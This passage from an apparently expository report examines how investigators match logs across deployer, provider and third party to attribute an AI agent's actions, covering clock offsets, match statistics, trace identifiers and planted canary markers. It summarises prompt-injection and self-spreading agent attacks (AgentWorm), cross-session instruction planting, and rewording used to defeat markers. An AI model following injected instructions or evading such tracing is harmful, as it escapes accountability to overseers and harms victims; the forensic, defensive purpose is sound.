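The bookshop's server recorded a request, a time and a name that the visiting program supplied. Many servers also record the visitor's network address, and larger services often record more. GitHub stores software projects and their histories, and its *Audit log events for your organization* describes what it logs. For a change of billing plan, the fields include the account that acted, the time, a request identifier, the visiting program's name for itself, and the identifier and permissions of the access token.

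An access token is a string that a program presents instead of a password. GitHub's log includes a hash of the token, so a deployer that still has the token could hash it the same way and look for a match. A matching hash is a much better link than the program's name, though a stolen token would also match.

None of these fields identifies a model or an account with a model's provider. They may not even show that an agent was involved, because an agent using its owner's token can appear under the owner's name.

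The third party's software writes the log, so an agent normally can't edit it without breaking into the machine that stores it. The third party may be able to edit it, however. For example, a bookshop that runs its own server can add or remove lines, and it has a motive to do so if it wants compensation.

A service can record much more when it also runs the agent. GitHub, for example, has its own coding agent, Copilot. Its *Agentic audit log events* lists a field that marks the actor as an AI agent, one for the agent's session, and one for the person who started it.

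In March 2026, GitHub announced that every change Copilot's cloud agent saves to a project now includes a link to the log of the session that made it (*Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*). The link is a ready-made mirrored entry, but it's only a line of text in the change's description, so an investigator should check that the session log contains the same change.

### A trace pattern for editing a file

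Suppose a user asks an agent to correct the bookshop's opening hours in a file on an outside service. Suppose also that the deployer runs the agent on its own machine and the provider keeps prompts and responses. The table below lists the entries each party's log should contain. It is original to this report, modelled on the Sasser tables, and nobody has tested it on real logs.

| Event | Deployer | Provider | Third party | Mirrored entries |
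|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for the change | User's message, with sender and time | Same message in the model's input, with session and account | None | Deployer and provider |
| The model requests the edit | Tool call with the file's name and the new text | Same tool call in the model's output | None | Deployer and provider |
| The agent's software sends the edit | Outgoing connection, if the machine logs its traffic | None | Incoming request, with account, token, address and time | Deployer and third party |
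| The service saves the file | None | None | New version of the file | None, but the new text should match the tool call |
| The service replies | Tool result | Same result in the model's next input | Outcome of the request | All three |

The entries for sending the edit most closely resemble the mirrored entries in the Sasser firewall logs. The deployer's and provider's logs contain a similar pair of entries for each call to the model.

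No connection appears in both the provider's log and the third party's. Anything they both record has passed through the deployer's software. If the deployer's log is missing or unreliable, the investigator has to match the other two logs by content, mainly the new text. A match would be good evidence if the text were a distinctive sentence, but poor evidence if it were new opening hours of "10:00 to 18:00", because agents all over the world may be writing the same thing. Chocron and colleagues avoid this problem by planting distinctive text for the agent to read.

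Sometimes the provider's text doesn't match the third party's at all. For example, the model could write a short program that moves every opening time in the file forward by an hour. The provider would then have only the program, and the third party would have only the new times. The deletion of the bookshop's catalogue is even harder to match because it left no new text.

Like the Sasser pattern, this one has no rule for how many entries are enough. A missing entry counts against the pattern only if the party would have recorded it. For example, if the provider doesn't keep this customer's prompts, the investigator can't conclude anything from the lack of a tool call in its log.

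### The agent as an infected host

The first row of the table can also be empty because no user asked for the edit. The agent may have read an instruction on a web page to change the file, and followed it. That agent corresponds to Roslan, which caught Sasser and passed it on, while an agent that a user told to do the damage corresponds to Selamat, the starting machine.

The misled agent's logs should have an incoming half and an outgoing half, as Roslan's did. In the incoming half, the deployer's transcript has a tool result containing the page's text, the provider's log has the same text in the model's next input, and the website's log has a request for the page. The outgoing half has the same pattern as the edit. Two third parties are now involved, and the one that supplied the instruction may not know that anything has happened.

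If the instruction came from another agent, that agent's deployer should have a record that the agent sent it. An investigator can then repeat the search in the second deployer's logs, just as an investigator of Sasser would go from Sahib to Roslan to Ramly.

A harmful instruction and the action it causes can be in different sessions. In another test by Bao and colleagues, one session of an agent wrote a harmful instruction into a file that the agent reads at startup. A later session received an ordinary request from its user and ran the harmful command. From the second session's transcript alone, the instruction would appear to come from the agent's own files. The investigator needs the first session's transcript to find out how the instruction got into the file.

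Agents can also pass instructions on repeatedly. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a self-spreading instruction and tested it on OpenClaw agents in an isolated network. Agents that accepted the instruction stored it, reloaded it in later sessions and sent it to other agents. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models and spread through up to five agents in a row.

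This is close to how a worm behaves, but the instruction travels in ordinary text. Sasser needed connections on particular ports, which an investigator could search for. A web page with a hidden instruction arrives like every other page the agent reads. Zhang and colleagues point out that the model doesn't distinguish text by its origin, so a stranger's message can influence it as the user's does.

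The text can also change as agents pass it on. When agents had to reproduce the instruction for the next agent, it tended to degrade, which was the main reason chains died out. A search for the original wording might therefore find only the first few agents.

Infection is also easier to establish in a computer than in an agent. If Roslan's security log shows that the worm's file arrived and ran, Roslan was infected. An agent may read a harmful instruction and ignore it, then make the same edit because its user wanted it. The transcript would contain both the instruction and the edit, and the investigator would still have to work out whether one caused the other.

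Agent instances are also harder to count than copies of Sasser. Siti Rahayu and colleagues mention that Sasser set a marker in memory to stop a second copy from running on the same machine, so finding the machine meant finding the copy. But one computer can run dozens of agent instances, all with the same network address and perhaps the same token. The bookshop can't tell them apart using its log, and even B might not be able to using its firewall log. B would need the session identifier from its own transcripts, and an outside service doesn't normally receive that identifier.

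One instance can also use several machines. OpenAI can run an agent's shell commands in a temporary container on its own servers, and it deletes the data when the container expires. If P, the provider in the bookshop case, had done this for run 27, the address in the shop's log would probably be P's, and B's firewall log would have no matching entry.

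## Matching one event across logs with different clocks and names

Matching firewall entries was easy in the Blaster study, partly because the researchers had synchronized all the clocks to one server and every machine wrote its log in the same format. The companies involved in an agent's action keep separate clocks and may use different names for the same account, machine or file.

*SoK Timeline based event reconstruction for digital forensics* (2025) argues that research on event reconstruction has concentrated on narrow tasks, such as building timelines and detecting tampering. The procedure below combines methods from several of these tasks, and nobody seems to have tested the combination on agents' logs.

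### The steps

1. Preserve the originals. Copy each log, hash it, record who has handled it, and work only on the copy.
2. Convert the entries to common fields, keeping each original line so that somebody else can check the conversion.
3. Estimate the difference between the clocks, with an upper and a lower limit.
4. Choose a time window wide enough to cover those limits and any delay between the two recorded events. List every entry in the window that could be the one wanted.
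5. Compare keys. A key is anything that both logs should contain if two entries describe the same event, such as a request identifier, a credential, a file's hash or an unusual string.
6. Score each candidate by how rarely an unrelated entry would match on the same keys.
7. Report the best candidate together with the runners-up, the keys that conflicted, and the number of accidental matches to expect.

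The bookshop's entry and B's entry look like this after the second step:

| Field | Shop's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Deletion request received | Deletion command sent |
| Time as written | 14:02:10 | 14:03:40 |
| Agent | The name of A's agent | Run 27 |
| Target | The shop's catalogue | A product list at the hosting company's address |
| Request identifier | None | None |

Two logs' records of the same event rarely match as written, but careful conversion can remove some kinds of mismatch. One log may use local time and the other universal time. One may contain an access token and the other only its hash, as GitHub's log does. A quotation mark in the model's output can become "%22" in a web server's log. Renaming a file doesn't change its hash, but the hash changes if a program alters a single line ending.

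No conversion will turn the name of A's agent into B's. The investigator should report that conflict even if everything else fits.

### Estimating the difference between two clocks

The offset between two clocks is the difference between their readings at a given moment, and drift is the gradual change in that difference. Willassen, in *Hypothesis-Based Investigation of Digital Timestamps*, writes a clock's reading at time *t* as

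*c*(*t*) = *b*(*t*) + *d*(*t*)

where *b*(*t*) is an ideal clock that only goes forward and *d*(*t*) is the deviation from it. With steady drift, *d*(*t*) is a sloping line. If somebody resets the clock, it jumps.

The difference between steady drift and a reset matters when an investigator has only a few measurements. Suppose a clock was 60 seconds slow at noon on Monday and 90 seconds slow at noon on Tuesday. If it drifted steadily, it was 75 seconds slow at midnight. If somebody reset it, it could have been 60 or 90 seconds slow at midnight, depending on when the reset happened.

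The best way to bound the offset between clocks is to use events whose order isn't in doubt. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) defines a "happened before" relation that doesn't depend on clocks. If one process does *a* and then *b*, *a* happened before *b*. The same is true if *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt, whatever their timestamps are. And if *a* happened before *b* and *b* before *c*, then *a* happened before *c*.

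Suppose another of B's agents bought a book from the shop at lunchtime. Both logs contain the shop's order number, so they describe the same purchase.

| Event | B's clock | Shop's clock |
|---|---|---|
| B's agent sends the order | 12:31:00.0 | |
| The shop receives it | | 12:29:30.3 |
| The shop sends a confirmation | | 12:29:30.5 |
| B's agent receives it | 12:31:00.8 | |

B's clock already read at least 12:31:00.0 when the shop received the order, so the shop's clock was at least 89.7 seconds behind. B's clock read at most 12:31:00.8 when the shop sent the confirmation, so the shop's clock was at most 90.3 seconds behind. In general, if B sends at *s* and gets the reply at *r*, and the shop receives at *x* and replies at *y*, then the shop's clock is behind by

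*s* − *x* ≤ offset ≤ *r* − *y*

The gap between the limits is the round-trip time minus the time the shop spent on the order, which here is 0.6 seconds. A quick exchange therefore gives a better estimate than a slow one.

Run 27 sent its command at 14:03:40 on B's clock, which was between 14:02:09.7 and 14:02:10.3 on the shop's clock. That matches the time of the deletion almost exactly, which counts against B. Without the clock correction, the catalogue would appear to have disappeared 90 seconds before run 27 sent the command.

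That assumes nobody reset either clock after lunch. Ordinary drift is unlikely to matter over an hour and a half. Lamport gives an error rate of at most about one part in a million for typical crystal clocks, or less than a tenth of a second a day. At that rate a clock would take nearly three years to lose 90 seconds, so the shop's clock was more likely set wrong.

### Other ways to check a clock

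Two parties won't always have a purchase in common. *A correlation method for establishing provenance of timestamps in digital evidence* (Schatz, Mohay and Clark, 2006) lists clock drift, time zones and tampering among the reasons to doubt a computer's timestamps. Willassen describes their method as comparing the times in a computer's store of visited web pages with the records of the servers that supplied those pages. Willassen notes that this checks the clock only for periods with such data, and that the investigator needs legal access to the servers' records.

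An agent that reads many web pages may make this easier, because a web server usually puts its own time in the header of its reply. *Timestamp analysis for quality validation of network forensic data* (2016) proposes collecting these headers from recorded network traffic and statistically comparing the times from several servers. If run 27 read forty pages and B kept the headers, B's log contains forty readings of web servers' clocks. Some will be wrong, but the median should be fairly reliable. Vanini, Hargreaves and colleagues (2024), in *Was the clock correct?*, use the term "time anchors" for reference points that help an investigator interpret timestamps.

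Willassen also describes a method by Gladyshev for an event whose time is uncertain. The investigator finds one event that must have come before it and one that must have come after it, both with times from a reliable outside source. Suppose a price-comparison service fetched one of the shop's product pages at 14:03:05 and got an error for the same page at 14:04:20. If the service's clock was right and the deletion caused the error, the deletion happened between those times, and the shop's clock, which read 14:02:10 at the deletion, was between 55 and 130 seconds slow. This estimate is much looser than the one from the purchase, but it doesn't rely on B's records.

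Willassen's own method tests a hypothesis about the clock without using an outside source. The investigator might assume, for example, that the clock was always right, then look for pairs of events where one caused the other. In Willassen's example, the cause is timestamped 9 February 2003 and its effect 12 December 2002, so the clock can't have been right throughout.

The same test would work on an agent's transcript, where a tool result must come after the tool call that produced it. A result with an earlier timestamp than its call means that the clock changed or somebody altered the file. Willassen stresses that such tests can refute a hypothesis about a clock but can't prove one. If every computer in an office is five minutes slow, the test won't detect it, because causes still come before their effects.

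### Events with no known order

Lamport calls two events concurrent if no chain of messages leads from one to the other, meaning that neither could have affected the other. His relation does not order such events. If two of B's instances never exchange information, events in one are concurrent with events in the other, and an investigator can order them only with clocks.

But the logs may not include every message. Lamport's example is a person who makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who makes a request on a second computer. The system has no record of the call, so it may put the friend's request first. Agents can also communicate outside the logs. One instance could leave a note in a shared document that another instance reads an hour later, and if the investigator doesn't have the document's history, the two instances will look unconnected.

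"Happened before" is also weaker than "caused". It means only that one event could have affected the other.

### How many matches are accidental?

Suppose the investigator now searches provider P's records for the deletion command. P's customers make 50 similar calls a second. Nobody has compared P's clock with the shop's yet, so the investigator allows for a difference of up to 60 seconds either way.

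The expected number of accidental matches is

*N* = *r* × *W* × *p*

where *r* is the rate of similar calls, *W* is the full length of the window, and *p* is the chance that an unrelated call shares the key. The window is 120 seconds long, so there are 50 × 120 = 6,000 candidates.

The hosting company's address is a useful key. If it appears in 1 in 10,000 unrelated calls, the investigator should expect 6,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.6 accidental matches among 6,000 such calls, which is far too many to justify accusing anyone. Suppose the command also names a file, products.csv, which appears in 1 in 100 calls. If the two keys are independent, the expected number of accidental matches falls to 0.006.

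The two keys may well not be independent. The hosting company may give every new shop a file called products.csv, in which case every call to that company has the same filename and the second key adds no information. The right figure for the second key is the chance that an unrelated call shares it, given that the call already shares the first.

| Keys compared | Expected accidental matches | Chance of at least one |
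|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | Practically certain |
| Address | 0.6 | 45% |
| Address and filename, independent | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| Address and filename, if half the calls to the host use that filename | 0.3 | 26% |
| Address and filename, if all of them do | 0.6 | 45% |

The last column is 1 − e⁻ᴺ, which assumes that unrelated calls arrive independently, but agents' calls often don't. If one of P's customers starts a hundred instances on the same clean-up job, they may all delete files within a minute, so the investigator should use the rate for that afternoon rather than a yearly average.

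P can check whether the keys are independent without knowing how they are related. P's log has 4.32 million similar calls a day, and about 432 of them should contain the address. If the keys are independent, about four of those 432 should also contain the filename. If P counts 400, the filename is nearly useless as a second key.

Narrowing the window can help as much as finding another key. If the investigator could limit the offset between the shop's clock and P's to the same 0.6 seconds, there would be only 30 candidates, and matching on the address alone would leave an average of 0.003 accidental matches. In practice the window would have to be wider, because many logs record only whole seconds and P's timestamps mark calls to the model, not the deletion itself.

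An expected number of 0.6 doesn't mean that a match has a 60% chance of being wrong. That also depends on how likely P's log was to contain the true call in the first place. Let *q* be that probability, and suppose that the true call would certainly match if it were there. If the investigator finds exactly one match, the odds that it is the right one are

*q* / ((1 − *q*) × *N*)

With *q* = 1/2, the match is right a little over 60% of the time if *N* = 0.6 and more than 99% of the time if *N* = 0.006. But if P was one of a hundred providers equally likely to have served the agent, *q* is 1/100, and even with *N* = 0.006 the match is right only a little over 60% of the time. An investigator who searches every provider's log until one matches should therefore report having done so.

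None of this covers deliberate imitation, such as somebody copying a rare string to frame B, because the calculation gives only the chance of a coincidence.

Even a very low *N* may not separate run 27 from B's other instances, which could share all of these keys.

### Linking connections by timing alone

If the logs have no useful keys, a series of events may still have recognisable timing. In *Detecting Stepping Stones* (2000), Zhang and Paxson used timing to find intruders who log in through a chain of hijacked computers, called stepping stones. Encryption can hide what the intruder types, but when the intruder resumes typing after a pause, data moves along every connection in the chain at nearly the same time.

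Their program treats a connection as idle once it carries no new data for half a second. It counts a coincidence when two connections stop being idle within 80 milliseconds of each other. It reports a pair only if coincidences occur in about 30% of the idle periods, the same connection always goes first, and several coincidences occur in a row. The method works well for human typing because people type irregularly. About a quarter of keystrokes come at least half a second after the previous one, and 1.6% come at least ten seconds after.

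The program found 21 of 23 known pairs among 3,831 connections in a day's traffic at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and it reported no false pairs. In traffic from the University of California at Berkeley, it found 32 real pairs that a search for matching text had missed.

The researchers also varied the settings. These are the numbers of false pairs in the Berkeley traffic when other computers could lie between the two connections:

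| Time allowed | One coincidence | Two in a row | Four in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 milliseconds | 162 | 5 | 0 |
| 80 milliseconds | 2,486 | 134 | 0 |
| 160 milliseconds | 10,131 | 995 | 28 |

A single match in time between two logs is very weak evidence, and a wider time window makes it much weaker. Requiring four consecutive matches removes nearly all the false pairs, for the same reason that matching on several independent keys is better than matching on one.

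This method might also link an agent's model calls to its outside actions. An agent's software probably sends most tool calls as soon as the model has finished writing them, so the shop might receive a request a fraction of a second after P's reply ends. Over a long session, the same short delay would recur many times. A fixed offset between P's clock and the shop's wouldn't hide this pattern, though Zhang and Paxson avoided clock differences by watching all the traffic from a single point on the network.

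Having many instances doesn't by itself prevent a match. Suppose each of B's forty instances sends requests at random times, about one every five seconds. The chance that a particular instance sends one in the 80 milliseconds after a given event is 1.6%, and the chance that it does so after four events in a row is less than one in ten million.

Near-identical instances don't act at random. One program may start them all at once, and they may then call the same services and wait for the same slow replies. Zhang and Paxson saw this problem on a small scale when an early version of their program reported two email sessions belonging to the same user as a stepping stone. Each session sent data about once a second, and the two sometimes synchronized. Programs that broadcast one message to many users also produced false coincidences. Forty agents on a shared schedule would have both problems.

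Timing is also much less useful when an agent processes something before passing it on. If the delay can be up to 20 seconds, the window has to be 20 seconds long, and each of the other 39 instances will send about four requests in that time. That produces about 156 accidental matches for every real one.

An intruder can defeat the method by adding a delay of more than 80 milliseconds, which Zhang and Paxson considered a significant concern. One response is to put a recognisable pattern, called a watermark, into the traffic. *Tracing Intruders behind Stepping Stones* describes a system in which the machine under attack inserts a watermark into its replies, and routers along the path look for it.

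Even a correct link may come from legitimate activity. Berkeley had more than 100 stepping stones a day, and virtually all of them were used for legitimate work. Most chains of agents are probably legitimate too.

### Shared identifiers and where they disappear

Software companies already have a better way to follow a request through many systems. They give the request a number, and each system passes the number to the next. Engineers call this distributed tracing and use it mainly to find faults.

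W3C's *Trace Context* (2019), a draft from the web's main standards body, defines a header called traceparent for this purpose. One of its examples is

00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01

The first two digits give the version of the format. The long part after them is the trace identifier, which every request in the same job shares. The shorter part after that identifies the individual request, and each system replaces it before calling the next one. The final two digits show whether the caller may have recorded the request.

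The trace identifier is 128 bits long. If systems choose it at random, practically no accidental matches are expected among 6,000 candidates. But it may not identify a single instance, because if one job started forty instances, they could all share it. In that case, the identifier for the individual request is the better key.

Agent software has begun to adopt shared trace identifiers. OpenClaw's *Privacy and trace context* says the assistant can put its own work, model calls and tool calls under one trace identifier, and can send a traceparent header with its requests to the model's provider. The July version of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, documents how a tool call can carry the same information. The parties still need to agree on field names. According to the protocol's proposal for this change, the logs would no longer match up if one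 party wrote "io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent" where another expected "traceparent".

A deployer can lose the identifier within its own systems. Kludex (2026), a programmer who added tracing to the protocol's Python library, notes that the library records nothing until the user configures it. According to Langfuse's *MCP Tracing*, the agent and the tool produce separate traces by default, and somebody has to link them deliberately. Busy systems may also record only a sample, such as one trace in a hundred. OpenClaw leaves session keys out of the tracing data it exports, so an investigator with the right trace would still have to find the matching transcript by other means.

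Matching events is harder between companies, because the standard security advice is to break the link at that boundary. *Context propagation*, from the documentation for the widely used tracing tools OpenTelemetry, suggests that a service might ignore identifiers from outsiders, who could forge them, and avoid sending out its own, which could reveal its internal structure. Splunk's *Application instrumentation recommendations* suggests dropping the headers that carry these identifiers at the firewall. The final version of W3C's *Trace Context* lets a service start a new trace for privacy reasons, but asks companies to do this as little as possible.

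This is reasonable advice for engineers who want clean data and no leaks, but following it removes the shared identifier where an investigator most needs it. A service could avoid most of the conflict by logging the incoming identifier as an unverified claim and using a new one for its own tracing. On the sending side, IBM documents a setting for its agent gateway that withholds customer and user details from outside tools but still passes on the trace identifier.

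That compromise would let an investigator match the request without learning whose it was. Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability*, a proposal for systems that run agents in large clusters, would send the trace with an identifier for the user who delegated authority. The identifier would help establish whose job run 27 was doing, but companies are least willing to send this kind of detail to strangers.

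An agent that works through a web browser may not send an identifier. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) excludes automatic browser support from the group's work.

Other identifiers are added or removed as standards change. *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification*, from MCP Servers, explains that the July version of the Model Context Protocol removed a session header that had grouped an agent's calls to the same tool. The new version also requires an agent's software to resend a request under a new identifier if the connection breaks before the reply arrives. One decision by an agent could therefore leave two entries with different request identifiers in a tool's log, and an investigator who expected one entry per decision might wrongly attribute the second to another instance of the agent.

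The deployer's and provider's logs are the easiest pair to match. OpenAI's *Debugging requests* recommends that customers log the unique identifier that the company returns with every reply. With that identifier, B and its provider could match a model call without estimating clock offset. If a request fails, a customer using OpenAI's Python library gets the identifier only if its own code catches the error, as OpenAI (2025) added to the library's instructions. The bookshop never receives the identifier, so an investigator still has to match its entry by time and content.

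## Tracing an outside observation to a provider's account with planted markers

When two logs share no distinctive string, an investigator can sometimes create one by putting unusual text where the agent will read it. The agent's software passes the text to the model, and the provider records it under the account the agent is using. Chocron and colleagues built a protocol on this idea and call the planted text a "canary". This report calls it a "planted marker".

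Suppose that a week after losing its catalogue, the bookshop starts getting hundreds of emails from an agent that demands refunds for books nobody bought. The shop complains to an authority, which in the protocol can be a police force, a platform's abuse team or another accountable organisation that providers have agreed to deal with. The authority answers one of the emails and includes the return code RMA-7T4Q19, one of the paper's examples. It notes the time, then asks providers to search the next few minutes of their logs for that code. If P finds the code in a session, it can identify the account behind the emails without the deployer's cooperation or knowledge. P can then warn the customer, suspend the agent, or give the authority the account's details if the law requires it.

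Some agents don't answer messages, so the authority has to guess where they will go next. It could leave a marked file, with an alarm that records when something opens it, on a server that an intruder is likely to search. Guessing is easiest when the agent keeps returning to one place or is working through a predictable list, such as a company's staff. It is much harder when the authority knows only that the agent prefers a certain kind of target.

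One code is enough if it reaches the model unchanged. A code of six random letters and digits has 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible values. Even if a million other sessions in the window each contained such a code, the chance that any of them matched would be about 1 in 2,200.

### Markers carried by meaning

A deployer who wants to stay hidden could have software reword everything before the model reads it. In chat tests from an earlier version of the paper, Chocron and colleagues recovered nearly all their exact codes when nobody reworded the text, but only about 20% when somebody did. (That version's appendix gives a figure of around 60%, so the size of the drop is uncertain.)

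Their answer is to use properties of a text's meaning and style as markers. In a conversation, the authority's messages might always give exact figures where a rough number would do, include Latin phrases, and present every choice as a dilemma. On a web page, the marker might be the kind of page it is, such as a wholesaler's parts list or a sports club's fixtures, which doesn't change when the text is reworded. The provider can't find these markers by searching for a string, so it uses a classifier, a program trained on examples to recognise each property.

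The protocol's main claim about hostile deployers is that removing such markers also removes information the agent needs. A scam agent has to respond to how its victim talks, and an agent breaking into a website has to read the site. The authority also picks its markers secretly from a long list. Even a deployer who knew the whole list would have to alter every item on it for every person and website the agent dealt with, because any of them might be working with the authority.

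### Requiring *m* of *k* markers

A single marker of this kind is weak evidence, since many innocent sessions contain exact figures. The authority therefore plants *k* markers, and the provider reports only sessions in which it finds at least *m*.

Suppose that each marker turns up in an unrelated session with probability *f*, independently of the others. The chance that an unrelated session passes the test is

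*P* = Σ C(*k*, *i*) *f* ⁱ (1 − *f* )ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *m* to *i* = *k*

where C(*k*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* markers from *k*. The chance of finding the right session is the same sum, with *f* replaced by the probability that a marker survives and the classifier detects it. The table uses invented values of 5% for *f* and 70% for survival, in a window with 10,000 unrelated sessions.

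| Markers required | Chance of finding the right session | Expected number of wrong sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.8% | 2,262 |
| 2 of 5 | 97% | 226 |
| 3 of 5 | 84% | 12 |
| 4 of 5 | 53% | 0.3 |
| 5 of 5 | 17% | 0.003 |
| 6 of 10 | 85% | 0.03 |

Requiring more of the five markers to match rules out wrong sessions, but it soon rules out the right one too. Planting more markers works much better. Requiring six matches out of ten markers finds the right session about as often as requiring three out of five, and it returns about 1/400 as many wrong ones.

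*Canary-Based Attribution of AI Agents under Paraphrasing Attacks*, a small follow-up experiment, found the same effect in 200 artificial chats. When detection required two surviving markers, planting three instead of two raised the detection rate after rewording from 47.5% to 78.5%. If markers survive independently, the 47.5% rate implies that each has a 69% chance of surviving, and the formula then predicts 77% detection with three markers. That is close to the observed rate, but the experiment used simple keyword lists and tested only two values of *k*.

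The properties are less likely to be independent in the wrong sessions. Customer-service chats, for example, tend to be full of exact figures, reference numbers and polite stock phrases together. The formula overstates the weight of properties that occur together, as with the bookshop's address and filename.

### Tests on conversations, web pages and break-ins

Chocron and colleagues tested meaning-based markers in three settings. The web figures below come from the earlier version of the paper, and the other figures come from the latest version. In each setting, the rewriting software had the full list of possible markers but no record of which ones the authority had planted.

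| Setting | Marked material | Markers required | Found, text unchanged | Found, text rewritten | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 180,000 artificial chats | 2 of 9 | Nearly all | 92% | 0.5% for each marker |
| Web | Pages drawn from a sample of 10,000 | 3 of 5 | Nearly all | 82% | None or almost none in about 7,000 pages |
| Cyber | Attacks on 15 practice websites | 5 of 7 | 100% | 84% | 3.8% of sessions |

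The conversation sample is very large, but a single small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, wrote the chats, inserted the markers and did the rewriting. Real people's messages are more varied. Detection after rewriting also depends heavily on how many markers are planted and how many the provider must find. It fell to 47% when the provider had to find four of the nine markers instead of two, and to 20% when it had to find two of only three.

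The web tests showed that markers can disappear even when nobody tries to remove them. Many agents strip a page down to its main text before the model reads it, which deletes codes hidden in the page's markup. Codes in the visible text nearly always survived simple stripping. When a language model chose which parts to keep, each kind of visible code still survived more than 60% of the time.

In the cyber tests, an agent had to break into a website and find a hidden code word. The detection rates are all multiples of 1/32, so they probably rest on only 32 sessions each. The researchers acknowledge that they picked the classifier's sensitivity after seeing the results. A much stricter setting cut false matches to 0.1% but found only 72% of the marked sessions, even when nobody had rewritten anything.

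A false-match rate of 3.8% would wrongly match 380 sessions in a window of 10,000. The true number could be lower, because the unmarked sessions in this test involved the same practice websites as the marked ones, and most of a provider's customers are doing something else. Even the web result isn't precise enough for a large provider. It had no false matches in 7,000 pages, but the true rate could still be about 1 in 2,300, or more than 400 wrong matches in a million sessions. Chocron and colleagues intend the output to be a ranked list for a human to review, which seems right, because a match like this isn't enough on its own to justify suspending an account.

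Keeping the choice of markers secret helps. The provider knew which seven of the 28 possible markers to look for. Someone who knew only the list of 28, and suspected every session that seemed to contain at least five of them, would have wrongly suspected 63% of the unmarked sessions.

The evidence that removing markers harms the agent is mixed. It is strongest for exact codes, where software that tried to strip out anything resembling a marker cut the agent's successful break-ins from 23 of 45 attempts to 4 of 45. With five meaning-based markers, the agent succeeded in 6 of 28 sessions (21%) without interference, 5 of 28 (18%) after general rewriting and 7 of 28 (25%) after rewriting aimed at the list of markers. With three, six and seven markers, the success rates did follow the expected order, highest without interference and lowest after targeted rewriting. But planting markers sometimes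 changed the success rate as much as removing them did, so these tests are too small to show how much rewriting reduces an attacker's success.

The researchers also didn't put the unmarked cyber sessions through the rewriting software. Rewriting might create some of the properties the classifier looks for, which would make the true rate of false matches higher than the measured rate.

### The cost of searching

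The work depends on how many sessions were active in the window, not on the size of the provider's whole log. Chocron and colleagues timed searches for exact codes in collections of 2,000 to 13,000 sessions. Providers already store text as tokens, the numbered fragments that a model reads, and searching these was about twice as fast as searching the characters. A provider could also split the work between many machines, so searching millions of sessions is plausible, though the researchers didn't run a search that large.

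Searching sessions by meaning takes more preparation. The provider has to run a classifier on every session in the window. It can save computation by reusing the activations from when its model first processed the text, but only if it was already storing them before anyone complained.

### Honest providers, hosted models and reachable agents

The protocol assumes that the provider searches honestly and that its records link each session to the right account. Chocron and colleagues exclude compromised or colluding providers. But the provider may also be the deployer, as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face intrusion. It would then be searching its own logs for evidence against itself, and the authority couldn't distinguish an honest "no match" from a false one.

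The authority could test for this by running its own agent on an ordinary account, planting a marker for that agent and including the marker in the request. If the provider failed to find the marker, its search would be broken or it would have a reason to lie. The provider might still find this marker and conceal another match, and the test wouldn't detect someone altering one particular session.

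Even when providers search honestly, the search can also fail because the agent's provider doesn't keep that customer's prompts or doesn't take part. If every participating provider reports no match, the authority learns very little, since the deployer could be running the model on its own machines.

Some serious attackers use hosted models. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code to spy on about thirty targets, and a lone attacker who used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. The protocol would therefore apply sometimes, but we can't tell how often from these cases. Attackers who run their own models are probably underrepresented among known cases, because no provider has records of their activity to report.

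The agent must also still be active and read what the authority has written. The researchers controlled what their test agents read, and they acknowledge that they haven't fully tested planting markers for an agent whose next move is uncertain. If an agent does its damage in a minute and never returns, the authority may have nowhere to put a marker.

### What a marker can show about a past act

If P finds RMA-7T4Q19 in a session on B's account, the match is strong evidence that the session read the authority's reply. Because the reply was part of an email conversation, the match is also good evidence that B's account produced the earlier refund demands.

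The match doesn't show who deleted the catalogue a week earlier. B has forty instances and a dozen customers, and the instance that sent the emails may have had nothing to do with the deletion. P could search only B's records for the afternoon of the deletion, which would leave far fewer calls to check than the 6,000 from all of P's customers. But sending nuisance emails is a poor reason to suspect B of the deletion, and the investigator would still need to find a matching command.

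A session that contains the code has read the marked text, but it may not have taken the action. For example, an agent might pass the marked email to another company's agent for translation, and the code would then appear in both companies' sessions. The provider should report both sessions, with their times, and look at what each one did next.

The same search can also trace a past act. Chocron and colleagues point out that a marker can be any text the agent read, even if nobody planted it deliberately, provided it is long enough to be unique within the window. If the bookshop's server had answered the deletion request with a unique receipt number, and B's software had passed that answer to the model, P's log would contain the number. Investigators could then link the deletion itself to B's account without needing the agent to return.

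This works only if the shop recorded the number, P hasn't yet deleted its logs, and run 27 called the model again after sending the command. The bookshop logged no such number and served every visitor the same pages that afternoon. A website could get this protection by putting a different visible code in every reply, but it would then be marking all its visitors, including innocent ones.

### Searching other customers' sessions

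Nearly all the sessions in a search window belong to people who have done nothing wrong, and many contain private conversations. The closest legal parallel may be the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a robbery obtained a warrant for Google's data on every phone within 150 metres of a credit union, from half an hour before the crime to half an hour after. They narrowed the list in stages until Google named three people, including Chatrie. The court held that acquiring Chatrie's location data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable government searches.

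Macdonald (2026) observes in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* that geofence warrants reverse the logic of most investigations, and that the 6–3 ruling doesn't ban them. Justice Kagan compared location data to private material such as emails and documents, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court limits use of 'geofence warrants' amid cellphone data privacy concerns* (2026). An agent's sessions often contain actual emails and documents, so the argument for protecting them seems at least as strong. But the case was about location data. The Fourth Amendment also restricts governments, so it wouldn't normally apply to a private company's abuse team, even though such a team could also be an authority under the protocol.

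A search for a random code is much less intrusive than the search in Chatrie's case. The provider does the searching itself, and all the authority learns about non-matching sessions is that they don't contain the code.

Searching sessions by meaning is harder to defend. The list of markers for web pages includes religion, health, gambling and political advocacy, so the classifier would be sorting customers' sessions by sensitive subjects. When it matched an innocent person's session by mistake, a human reviewer would read that session. A dishonest authority could also ask, without planting a marker, who had been reading about a certain religion or campaign on a particular afternoon.

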